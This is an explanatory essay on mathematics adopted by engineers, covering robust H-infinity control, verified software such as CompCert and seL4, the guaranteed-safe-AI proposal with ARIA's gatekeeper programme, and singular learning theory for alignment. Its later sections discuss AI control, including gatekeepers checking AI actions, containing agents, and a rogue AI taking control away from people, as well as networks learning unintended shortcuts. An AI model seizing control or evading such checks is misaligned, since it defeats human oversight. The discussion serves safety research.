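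1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0 and *d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0

With *q* = σ = 60, both *f* and *d* are 10, so the first condition requires *m* to be below 1.01 and the second requires it to be above 0.92. An actuator 1% stronger than expected is enough for the optimal controller to lose control of the plant. Raising *q* and σ further can make the safe range arbitrarily narrow, although control engineers had often raised them because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors.

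Like the proof that no perfect program checker exists, this was a useful negative result. It shows that optimality doesn't guarantee any margin for error, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so designers have to check each controller's margin separately. LQG calculations are still common inside model predictive control, a widely used industrial method, perhaps because sensible choices of *q* and σ seldom lead to such narrow margins.

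### The small-gain theorem

The electrical engineer George Zames had already published a way to reason about unknown errors, the *small-gain theorem*, in 1966. The *gain* of a stable system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of its energy. To use the theorem, an engineer draws the real system as two boxes that feed each other in a loop. One box holds everything in the model, including the controller, and the other holds the modelling error. The loop is stable if the product of the two gains is less than 1.

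Suppose the first box has a gain of 0.8 and the error has a gain of 1.2. A disturbance of size 1 returns from its first trip around the ring with a size of at most 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, from its second with at most 0.96², and so on. The total can't exceed

1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25

so the signal stays bounded. An error with a gain of 0.5 would keep the total below 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. The sum is finite whenever the error's gain is below 1/0.8 = 1.25, so this loop tolerates any stable modelling error smaller than that. The engineer needs a limit on the error's size but no description of the error itself.

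The test is sound, but it raises false alarms because it ignores the error's sign and timing. Take a loop in which a disturbance *x* dies away at a rate that depends on a constant error Δ:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 0.8Δ*x*

If Δ = 1.25, the two terms cancel and the disturbance never dies away, so raising the limit would make the test unsound. If Δ = −10, the disturbance dies away nine times as fast as with no error, but the test raises a false alarm because the error's gain of 10 is far over the limit. More false alarms occur when a plant has errors in several separate parts, because the basic test also allows for combinations of errors that cannot occur. In 1982, Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, written μ, which reduces these alarms by accounting for where each error enters.

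The bound also doesn't cover performance. A loop can be stable and still amplify a disturbance 25 times, which would be unacceptable in an airliner. The assumption gap is in the limit on the error, which engineers have to establish from physics or tests of the plant. If a thruster loses half its force and the error exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

### From Hardy spaces to two equations

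The theorem gives designers a target, since lowering the gain of the first box lets the system tolerate a larger error. *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981) turned this into a precise optimisation problem. Zames noted that the classical methods of control design still dominated many areas but were hard to express mathematically, partly because nobody had stated clearly what they were for.

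For a linear plant with one input and one output, the gain is the peak of the frequency response, which is the largest amplification of the input at any frequency. Mathematicians had long studied the same quantity. The response of a stable system is a function of a complex variable *s* that is smooth and bounded on the right half of the complex plane. These functions form a *Hardy space* called H∞ ("H-infinity"), and a function's largest magnitude on that half-plane is its *H∞ norm*. Hardy spaces belong to complex analysis and operator theory, the study of functions that act on whole signals.

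Zames wanted to reduce the sensitivity, *S* = 1/(1 + *PC*), which measures how much of a disturbance remains after feedback. Here *P* is the plant's response and *C* is the controller's. Some plants first move the wrong way, which limits how small *S* can be. For example, when a pilot pulls the nose up, many aircraft sink slightly before they climb. Such a plant has a point *z* in the right half-plane where *P*(*z*) = 0, so *S*(*z*) = 1 whatever controller we choose.

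Suppose an engineer cares mostly about slow disturbances and so multiplies *S* by the weight *W*(*s*) = 1/(*s* + 1). Without feedback, the peak of *WS* is 1. If *z* = 3, then *WS* equals 0.25 at *s* = 3. A function in H∞ is never larger inside the half-plane than its peak along the edge, so no controller can bring the peak below 0.25. A plant that moves the wrong way for longer might have *z* = 1/3, which raises the limit to 0.75.

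With several such points, the designer needs the function with the smallest peak among those that take given values at all of them. Finding it is a problem called *Nevanlinna–Pick interpolation*, which Georg Pick and Rolf Nevanlinna studied in the 1910s for reasons unconnected with control. The link attracted prominent operator theorists to control theory, and by 1984 they and the engineers had a general solution. But the method required solving several equations of increasing size, and the controllers were very complicated.

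*State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) reduced the work to solving two *Riccati equations*, quadratic equations whose unknowns are matrices. Control engineers already knew equations of this kind from LQG design. The designer chooses a target gain γ, and a computer solves the equations for two matrices, *X* and *Y*. If suitable solutions exist and the largest eigenvalue of *XY* is below γ², the formulas give a controller that keeps the gain below γ. If not, no controller can, and the designer has to choose a larger γ.

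One equation is enough if the controller can measure the whole state. Suppose wind moves a cart at speed *w* and the controller moves it at speed *u*, so d*x*/d*t* = *w* + *u*, and the designer wants to limit both the position error *x* and the effort *u*. The equation becomes

*X*²(1 − 1/γ²) = 1

and the controller is *u* = −*Xx*. A target of γ = 1.25 gives *X* = 1.67 and an actual worst-case gain of 1.17. The optimal controller of the 1960s corresponds to an infinite γ, which gives *X* = 1 and a worst-case gain of 1.41. The H∞ controller is better in the worst case, but its average cost under random noise is 13% higher. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, acknowledged this kind of trade: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

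### Controllers that engineers could read

Software arrived quickly. MathWorks, which makes the engineering package MATLAB, published a Robust Control Toolbox in 1988, according to *Publications by Michael G. Safonov*. Airbus later used H∞ methods for a few spacecraft, but not in its daily work. The first was an optical communications project in 1998, and the others included Mars Express in 2003.

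One reason was the size of the controllers. A controller from the 1989 formulas has as many internal variables as the plant model, plus any that the designer's weights add. *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved* (Apkarian and Noll, 2017) gives the example of damping oscillations in a power grid, where the model has 90 variables, one input and one output. By the paper's formula, a full controller for it has 90² + 2 × 90 + 1 = 8,281 adjustable numbers. A practical PID controller, the usual industrial choice, has four. Three set how strongly it responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and the fourth sets a filter.

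An engineer can see what each number in a PID controller does and adjust it on site, which nobody can do with 8,281 numbers. Designers could shrink a large controller afterwards, but this might spoil the performance they had just optimised. *Structured Control for Future European Launchers* (2017), which covers work on rockets, reports that earlier robust designs performed well in tests but could be complex to implement because of their high order. Choosing the weights was another obstacle for non-specialist engineers.

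In *fixed-structure synthesis*, engineers choose the controller's form, such as a PID controller with a filter, and an algorithm searches for the parameter values that minimize the H∞ norm. Apkarian and Noll published such an algorithm in 2006, and MATLAB has included it since 2010 as the function hinfstruct. For the power grid, they used a controller with eight internal variables and 81 adjustable parameters. The same search can fit one controller to several plants at once. In a study of an F-16, researchers imposed three requirements on the undamaged aircraft and three on each of six failure cases.

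The new problem is much harder than the old one. For many useful structures, deciding whether any stabilising controller exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Apkarian and Noll settled for a local optimum, where small changes to the numbers bring no improvement but very different numbers might. Their title therefore somewhat overstates the result. This limitation matters less for safety, because once the search has produced a controller, a computer can calculate its H∞ norm separately, and the small-gain guarantee doesn't depend on whether a better controller exists. But if the search finds nothing, the engineer doesn't learn whether the task is impossible.

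### Rosetta and routine use

The best-known application is Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe, which left Earth in 2004. In 2011, engineers noticed the probe was pointing slightly off target and traced the fault to a thruster that had lost efficiency. Airbus designed new controllers with hinfstruct in March 2014 and uploaded them in May, just before the final approach to the comet. The lander touched down that November. Apkarian and Noll write that the mission depended on redesigning the controllers, but no published comparison shows whether a redesign using ordinary tuning would have worked as well as one using hinfstruct.

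Other uses also gave good results, with little measurement of the gain. In *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle*, Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues (2017) list earlier uses on the French satellite Microscope and in piloted flight tests. They expected the method to reduce the tuning that engineers do before each VEGA rocket mission. *Structured H-infinity Control Design for the VEGA Vehicle*, by the same team, describes the first step in transferring the method to industry, which was to show that it could reproduce the rocket's existing controller. This gave no improvement in flight, but it let engineers check an unfamiliar method against a design they already trusted. Sagliano, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2021) have since applied the method to a reusable rocket's descent through the atmosphere in *Robust Control for Reusable Rockets via Structured H-infinity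 Synthesis*.

By 2015, engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, who had not invented the method, were using hinfstruct as part of their industrial process. Robust control therefore gets adoption level 4, although its documented routine use is mostly in aerospace, and industrial control engineers rate its impact far below PID's. It does not get level 5 because no certifier or standard is known to accept an H∞ bound as evidence in its own right. Airbus still writes requirements for its satellites as classical margins, such as tolerance of a doubling in gain.

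The lag is 34 years, from Zames's 1981 paper to routine use in 2015. It would be 17 years if we counted Airbus's occasional use, which began in 1998, and 49 if we started from the small-gain theorem. The last stage, from the fixed-structure algorithm to its routine use, took only nine years.

### Was it an import at all?

One could object that engineers built robust control themselves and picked up mathematics as they needed it. Zames trained as an engineer. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), he got the idea of using functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes operator theory, from a graduate course the mathematician Isadore Singer taught at MIT. He was already interested in amplifiers and other feedback systems with imperfect parts. Doyle had two degrees in electrical engineering when he published his counterexample. Six years later he earned a doctorate in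 mathematics, on interpolation and optimal control, according to MDWiki's *John Doyle (engineer)*.

Robust control still counts as an import, because an import is defined by where the mathematics came from, regardless of who applied it. Hardy spaces and Nevanlinna–Pick interpolation were more than half a century old in 1981, and no control problem had prompted them. Mathematicians also helped apply them to control. Bill Helton, one of Zames's collaborators, has a doctorate in mathematics, according to his UC San Diego staff page.

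The contribution of the imported mathematics is less clear. In 1977, Mageirou and Ho used game theory to develop a feedback theory for minimising gain. Safonov and Fan write that other researchers independently rediscovered it ten years later as the Riccati approach to H∞ control. Engineers might therefore have reached the 1989 equations without Hardy spaces. They also now make little use of interpolation in their daily work, because the 1989 solution returned to tools they already used and the 2006 algorithm relies on non-smooth optimisation instead. Doyle maintained that operator theory was still central to the 1989 solution, though in a simpler way. For working engineers, the main legacy is probably the H∞ norm, which gives them a single number to reduce and a clear reason to do so.

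The objection does point to a real difference between seeking mathematics for a known problem and seeking uses for existing mathematics. Control engineers had a submarine that surfaced in simulations and an aircraft study that had disappointed its designers, so they were searching for a theory of model error. Ghrist had a sheaf-based tracking method and was looking for a user. But the same mathematics can be in both situations at different times. Safonov and Fan write that in 1975, nine years after Zames published the small-gain theorem, control theorists still regarded it as "an exotic plaything". A year later, Safonov and Michael Athans were using it to calculate stability margins.

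## Type theory: machine-checked software and the attempt to extend it to AI

The small-gain theorem can show that a control loop is stable, and Astrée can show that a program has no run-time errors, but neither shows that a program does everything its designers specified. A proof of that can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for people to check reliably, so engineers have computers check it. The software they use relies on type theory, which Bertrand Russell began in the 1900s to keep paradoxes out of mathematics.

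### How a computer checks a proof

Programmers use types to catch mistakes. If a program passes text to a function that takes a number, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. In the type theory behind the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

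To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we write a function that takes a pair (*p*, *q*) and returns (*q*, *p*). If the function returned (*p*, *q*) instead, the result would have the type "A and B" rather than "B and A", so the checker would reject it. It can do this without any information about what A and B mean.

People and programs can search for a proof by any method, because a small program called the kernel re-checks the finished proof. A bug in the search tools may waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, uses a simpler type theory in which proofs are not values, but it can export its proofs to a small independent checker.

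### CompCert

CompCert, which Leroy described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* in 2009, narrows the gap between C code and machine code that Astrée's proofs leave open. It is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiling a correct program does not introduce errors. The theorem covers every source program *S*, compiled program *C* and behaviour *B*:

if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*), *S* ⇓ *B* and *B* ∉ Wrong, then *C* ⇓ *B*

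The first condition means that the compiler accepted *S* and produced *C*. The second means that *S* runs with behaviour *B*, which includes all its inputs and outputs. "Wrong" is the set of erroneous behaviours, such as reading outside an array. The compiled program therefore does what the source program does, provided the source never goes wrong, and Astrée can prove conditions of this kind.

A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so ordinary testing is needed to show whether CompCert is useful. On a small set of test programs, the code it produced ran 12% slower on average than code from GCC, a standard compiler, with GCC's usual optimisations on.

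Finding a good way to assign a program's variables to registers is hard, so Leroy left that part of CompCert to unverified code and used a small verified checker to check the result. Registers are the few fast storage slots that hold the values a processor is working on, and two variables that a program needs at the same time can't share one. Suppose a program needs *x* and *y* at the same time, and later *y* and *z*, but never *x* and *z*. The checker only has to confirm that *x* and *y* have different registers and that *y* and *z* do. If either pair shares a register, the compiler stops.

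The whole development took 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of them proof, and three person-years. It had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018, according to the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

By 2011, researchers had tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found errors in all eleven and reported 325 bugs. In CompCert, they found six errors that made it silently produce wrong code. In one, it compared −1 with a value of 0 or 1 as if both were unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into the largest number available. All six errors were in the unverified code that prepares a program for the verified part.

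Two more bugs came from the formal description of the processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but CompCert tried to put −44,432 there. The description left out this limit, so the proof was correct for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught the mistake.

The researchers then tested the version of CompCert under development for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it produced wrong code. They found such cases in every other compiler they tested. According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, later tests found that new support for 64-bit integers sometimes made CompCert stop with an internal error. This is consistent with the theorem, because a compiler that stops has not produced wrong code.

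Leroy listed what users still have to trust: the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the unverified parts, the software that turns the Coq code into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the descriptions, and the two processor bugs suggest he was right.

CompCert gets adoption level 4. According to Wikipedia's *CompCert*, it is now developed by AbsInt, the company behind Astrée. By 2018, Airbus had included it in the newer avionics software process described earlier. Leroy dates the first machine-checked proof of a compiler to 1972, though that compiler handled only arithmetic expressions, so the lag is at most 46 years.

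### seL4

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof in Isabelle/HOL that a kernel with 8,700 lines of C implements its specification. The proof covered all the C except 1,200 lines that start the machine.

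The team proved that the specification allows everything the C code does. For example, if the specification lets the kernel switch to any program that is ready to run, the C code may take the first one in a queue. This is correct only if every program in the queue is always ready. A fact like this is called an *invariant*, and the team had to show that no kernel operation could break it. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took most of the effort.

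The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, nine of them spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, compared with 16 found through earlier use of the kernel. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that other parts relied on. Even so, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that the team had kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes.

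The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware were all correct. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the team later extended the proof to the compiled machine code and to security properties. The proof still can't show that the specification is what users want. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say they had proved only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

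DARPA later used seL4 in a programme called HACMS, in which hired attackers tried to hack real vehicles. The verified components withstood the attacks, including on a manned helicopter, as Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI*. This puts seL4 at adoption level 2 at least. The helicopter test was a research trial, so it is not evidence of routine use.

### A proposal to do the same for AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to offer guarantees of this kind, which testing can't provide, about what the systems do to the world. The proposal has three components:

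- A *world model* predicts what would happen as a result of anything the AI might do. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety and include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign probabilities.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example by setting an upper limit on the probability of a given harm.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The best evidence is a proof, but a sound upper limit on the probability of failure would also do.

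Each component can be stronger or weaker. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formal account of everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues list eleven levels of verifier, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and count only the top three as strong.

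Suppose an AI system helps keep the frequency of a power grid within 0.5 hertz of its target. Let *x* be the present deviation, *u* the correction the AI proposes, and *w* the disturbance from changes in supply and demand before the next correction. A very simple world model would be:

next *x* = *x* + *u* + *w*, with *w* between −0.1 and 0.1

The specification is that *x* always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier accepts a correction only if *x* + *u* is between −0.4 and 0.4, because the disturbance can change it by up to 0.1. If the AI proposes anything else, a backup controller applies *u* = −*x*/2, which reduces the deviation to 0.25 or less before the disturbance. A grid that starts within its limits therefore never leaves them.

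This proof holds however the AI chooses *u*, so the AI could be a neural network of any size, and its developers could retrain it without a new proof. But the proof holds only while *w* stays within the limit of 0.1. If a power station fails and *w* is −0.6, the frequency can leave its allowed range. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want such systems to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and hand over to a trustworthy backup if they find any. In this example that might come too late, because a single large disturbance is enough to break the specification.

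### Category theory as a modelling language

A realistic model of a grid would need many parts. Engineers might model a battery as a set of differential equations, the control software as a machine that moves between a finite number of states, and demand as a random process. Each description has its own notation and methods of proof, and combining them by hand can easily introduce mistakes.

Category theory could provide a common language. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane developed it in the 1940s to relate different branches of mathematics to each other. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining arrows end to end. If the objects are kinds of signal and the arrows are models that turn one signal into another, joining two models gives a new model. The order in which we group them makes no difference:

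(*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f* = *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*)

The hope is that guarantees will combine in the same way. Suppose one team proves that, in its model, changes in demand disturb the frequency by at most 0.06 hertz, and another proves a limit of 0.04 hertz for changes in supply. Together, the two proofs establish the 0.1 hertz limit that the verifier needs. The first team can then improve its model without anyone redoing the rest of the proof, as long as the 0.06 hertz limit still holds in the new model.

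Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most database software. Databases are an encouraging precedent for a common language, but a well-designed database can still be full of false records. Category theory can likewise ensure that models fit together, but their builders still have to make them accurate.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to developing these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

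The original plan had three technical areas. The first was to build the language and software for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second to train AI systems to use them, and the third to apply the results in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. Together they would produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with such a gatekeeper checking it.

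ARIA funded 22 teams to work on the theory. Six of their project titles, including "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", mention categories or category theory, and at least three others use terms from the field. Other teams work on more established methods, including neural network verification.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit, and later moved the money to the language and software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help.

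ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. It had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but AI progress proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can easily get the same AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

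The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also invites further proposals on a rolling basis and plans to have a separate team attack each verified system.

The physical application that ARIA describes most fully is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes, and is working with companies on tools. No AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee is known to have entered use through the programme, so the programme's use of category theory is at adoption level 1 at most.

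The programme's plans for power grids show how much its aims have changed. Under the original plan, AI would have helped run energy networks behind a gatekeeper. By November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. A firewall is software, so the proof would have to model computers and attackers but not the grid. Ammann still lists planning and controlling energy systems among the possible later uses.

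### Can a world model cover the harms?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI has three premises:

1. A proof about what an AI will do to the world is really a proof about a model of the world.
2. The proof rules out a harm in reality only if the model covers every way in which the AI could cause that harm.
3. For the harms of greatest concern, such as an AI that takes control away from people, a model like that may be unobtainable, because it would have to cover human behaviour, institutions and much else.

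If all three are true, the guarantee may not reach the harms that motivated it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first premise, which is just as true of CompCert and seL4. The second premise needs some care, because a model can cover a possibility without describing it in detail. The grid model gives a range for the disturbances without explaining them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by listing what each person might do without assigning probabilities. The seL4 proof already treats programs this way. It allows them to do anything, including attack the kernel, and shows that the kernel still meets its specification.

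That approach works for a kernel because the kernel controls what programs can do to it, but an AI that gives advice has no such control over its users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sharpen a kitchen knife. If the world model allows the user to do anything, it includes a user who stabs somebody, so the verifier has to reject the answer, along with nearly every other useful answer. The verifier would be sound, but almost all of its rejections would be false alarms. Ruling out the unlikely behaviours would require a good model of people, which, under the third premise, we may be unable to get.

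One of Dalrymple and colleagues' replies to the third premise is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Running the system for short periods, with a fresh check before each, keeps *n* small for each check, but the risk still adds up over many periods. Someone also has to justify the value of ε by means other than the proof.

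They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need one. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, whereas the verifier needs one that covers every harmful plan. The AI's model might also exist only as billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

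Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write world models, because a regulator can challenge an assumption that is written down. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and a precise-looking probability could give people more confidence than the model deserves.

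The proposal is much more convincing in narrow domains such as power grids. Engineers understand the physics of a grid well and can test a model of it against years of continuous frequency measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. Their examples include protecting power grids and water supplies from cyberattack, building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and adding remote off-switches to AI hardware.

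In these cases the third premise is much less plausible, but the guarantee also covers less. A secure grid gives a rogue AI, or a person misusing one, fewer ways to cause harm, but the AI could still do harm elsewhere. With its new emphasis on resilience, ARIA comes close to accepting this trade-off, although it attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to this objection.

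### How far the seL4 precedent goes

ARIA's cybersecurity projects closely resemble seL4. They concern software written in languages with an exact meaning, and there is often a clear account of what the software should do. The main obstacle for seL4 was the effort the proof required, which Ammann expects AI systems that write proofs to reduce. A verified kernel could also help contain an AI agent, because the proof holds whatever the programs running on it do.

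The precedent is weaker for guarantees about an AI's effects on the world. Klein and colleagues spent about four months of one person's time on the abstract specification and 11 person-years on the proof specific to seL4, roughly 33 times as much. For a general-purpose AI, the specification and the world model would probably be harder than the proof, and making proofs easier does not supply either one. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and ARIA is funding tools to help people audit both.

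The seL4 team also stopped its proof at the hardware, which it assumed would work correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Engineers modeling a processor can consult its manual and test thousands of identical copies. A world model for a general-purpose AI would have to cover the hardware as well as people and institutions, which have no such documentation and change in response to the AI.

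## Singular learning theory: algebraic geometry applied to neural networks

Programmers wrote seL4 line by line, whereas training sets a neural network's parameters. Two networks with the same training score can work differently inside and behave differently later. *Singular learning theory* (SLT) describes which of these networks an idealised kind of training is most likely to produce. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations.

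### Many settings, one function

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the correct output is always zero. Any pair of settings that contains a zero is perfect, such as (0, 5) or (2, 0), and on a graph these pairs form a cross. If a model instead adds *w*₁ times one input to *w*₂ times a second, unrelated input, and the correct output is again always zero, only (0, 0) is perfect.

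Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that the loss (the error that training reduces) curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. A model that meets these conditions is *regular*, and any other is *singular*. A standard rule for comparing regular models applies a penalty of ½ log *n* per parameter, where *n* is the number of training examples. Neural networks are singular, so the rule penalizes them too heavily for parameters that the data hardly constrain.

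Let *K* be the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. With suitably scaled inputs, *K* = *w*₁² + *w*₂² for the adding model and *K* = *w*₁²*w*₂² for the network. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how quickly we run out of good settings as we demand more accuracy. If *V*(ε) is the volume of settings with *K* below ε, then for small ε it is roughly proportional to

ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

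where the *multiplicity* *m* is a secondary correction. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.0001, about 0.008% of the settings are good enough in the adding model, compared with 5.6% in the network.

### What the algebraic geometry does

The centre of the cross, where two lines of perfect settings meet, is a *singularity*. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, for purely mathematical reasons, that a change of coordinates can always simplify such points. In the new coordinates, *K* is a product of even powers, *u*₁^(2*k*₁) × *u*₂^(2*k*₂) and so on, times a factor that is never zero. The change also multiplies areas by |*u*₁|^*h*₁ × |*u*₂|^*h*₂ and so on. For each coordinate that appears in *K*, we calculate (*h* + 1)/(2*k*). The smallest of these values is λ, and *m* is the number of coordinates that share it.

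The network's *K* = *w*₁²*w*₂² already has this form, with *k* = 1 and *h* = 0 for both coordinates. Each coordinate gives ½, so λ = ½ and *m* = 2.

The adding model needs the substitution *w*₁ = *u*, *w*₂ = *uv*, which turns *K* into *u*²(1 + *v*²). The factor in brackets is never zero, and the substitution multiplies areas by |*u*|, so *k* = 1 and *h* = 1. This gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and *m* = 1.

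Watanabe used these numbers to describe Bayesian learning, which gives every setting a probability and updates it with each example. The *free energy* of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the weight that the region receives, so a lower value means a more probable region:

free energy ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

Here *L* is the loss at the region's best setting. With 10,000 examples, log *n* is 9.2 and log log *n* is 2.2, so the complexity terms are 9.2 for the adding model and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for the network. If these were two regions of one larger model with the same loss, Bayesian learning would give the second about 900 times the posterior probability of the first, ignoring constants. A regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2, which reduces the formula to the classical rule.

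Statisticians already use the theory to choose between singular models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes the theory as the basis of a selection criterion called sBIC. But nobody can work out λ by hand for a modern language model, so researchers have to estimate it.

### Estimating λ with a random walk

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a version of λ for the region around a single trained network. To estimate it, a program starts at the trained parameters and lets them wander at random. One force pulls them towards low loss and another pulls them back to the start. The estimate is

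*n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where *n*β sets the strength of the first pull. If the data constrain only a few directions, the parameters can wander far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

Without the second pull, the average excess loss for the adding model is 1/(*n*β), which gives the correct estimate of 1. For the network, even a perfect random walk gives 0.41 instead of the correct 0.5 when the parameters stay between −1 and 1 and *n*β is 10,000. Making *n*β a hundred times larger raises the estimate only to 0.44.

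The first tests used very small networks. Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to apply SLT to alignment, points to work by Chen and colleagues in 2023 on a toy network that has to store more features than it has room for. They estimated λ for competing solutions and found evidence that Bayesian learning would switch from a simpler solution to a more complex one as the data increased. Another early project trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Vaintrob (2025) recalls in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that he and Nina Panickssery found the estimate of λ tracked the description length of the learned algorithm, whether the network had memorised the answers or learned a general method. These tests did not settle whether a simpler measure, such as the curvature of the loss, would have worked as well.

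Timaeus, a research organisation that launched in October 2023 to apply SLT to alignment, then worked with a language model of 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues used λ to mark stages in its training, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer patterns, and then formed two kinds of component that together let it continue a phrase it had seen before. The researchers did not determine the main change in the fifth stage.

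### From training data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for using singular learning theory in alignment. Most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, for example by adding examples of good answers. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does in situations that training did not cover. Two networks with different structures can give the same answers on every test and still behave differently in those situations. If researchers could measure internal structure, they could tell such networks apart and choose data that would produce the structure they want.

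The free energy formula shows how a network could learn the wrong behaviour even when its training data specifies exactly what the developers want. Suppose the intended behaviour fits the data best, but a shortcut has a loss only 0.001 higher and a λ lower by 10. Bayesian learning favours the shortcut as long as *n*/log *n* is below 10/0.001 = 10,000, which means up to about 117,000 examples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error may be enough, and that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. They reply to the first objection that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe at higher pressures. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) makes the same comparison. It is a fair argument for having some theory of how networks learn, but a weak one for singular learning theory in particular, because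 thermodynamics developed alongside the steam engine and was not brought in from another field.

### Choosing an algorithm by choosing the data

Wang and Murfet (2026) tested parts of this argument in *Patterning*. Their main tool, the *susceptibility*, estimates how a measured property of a network would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They calculate it from the same kind of random walk. If the property tends to fall whenever the loss on an example falls, giving that example more weight should lower the property. *Patterning* runs the calculation backwards, starting with a desired change in the property and finding the example weights that should cause it.

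In one experiment, networks learned to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. "Nested" accepts only properly nested strings, such as (()), while "Equal-Count" accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, including )(. The training data left out strings on which the rules disagree, so researchers could later use them to test which rule a network had learned.

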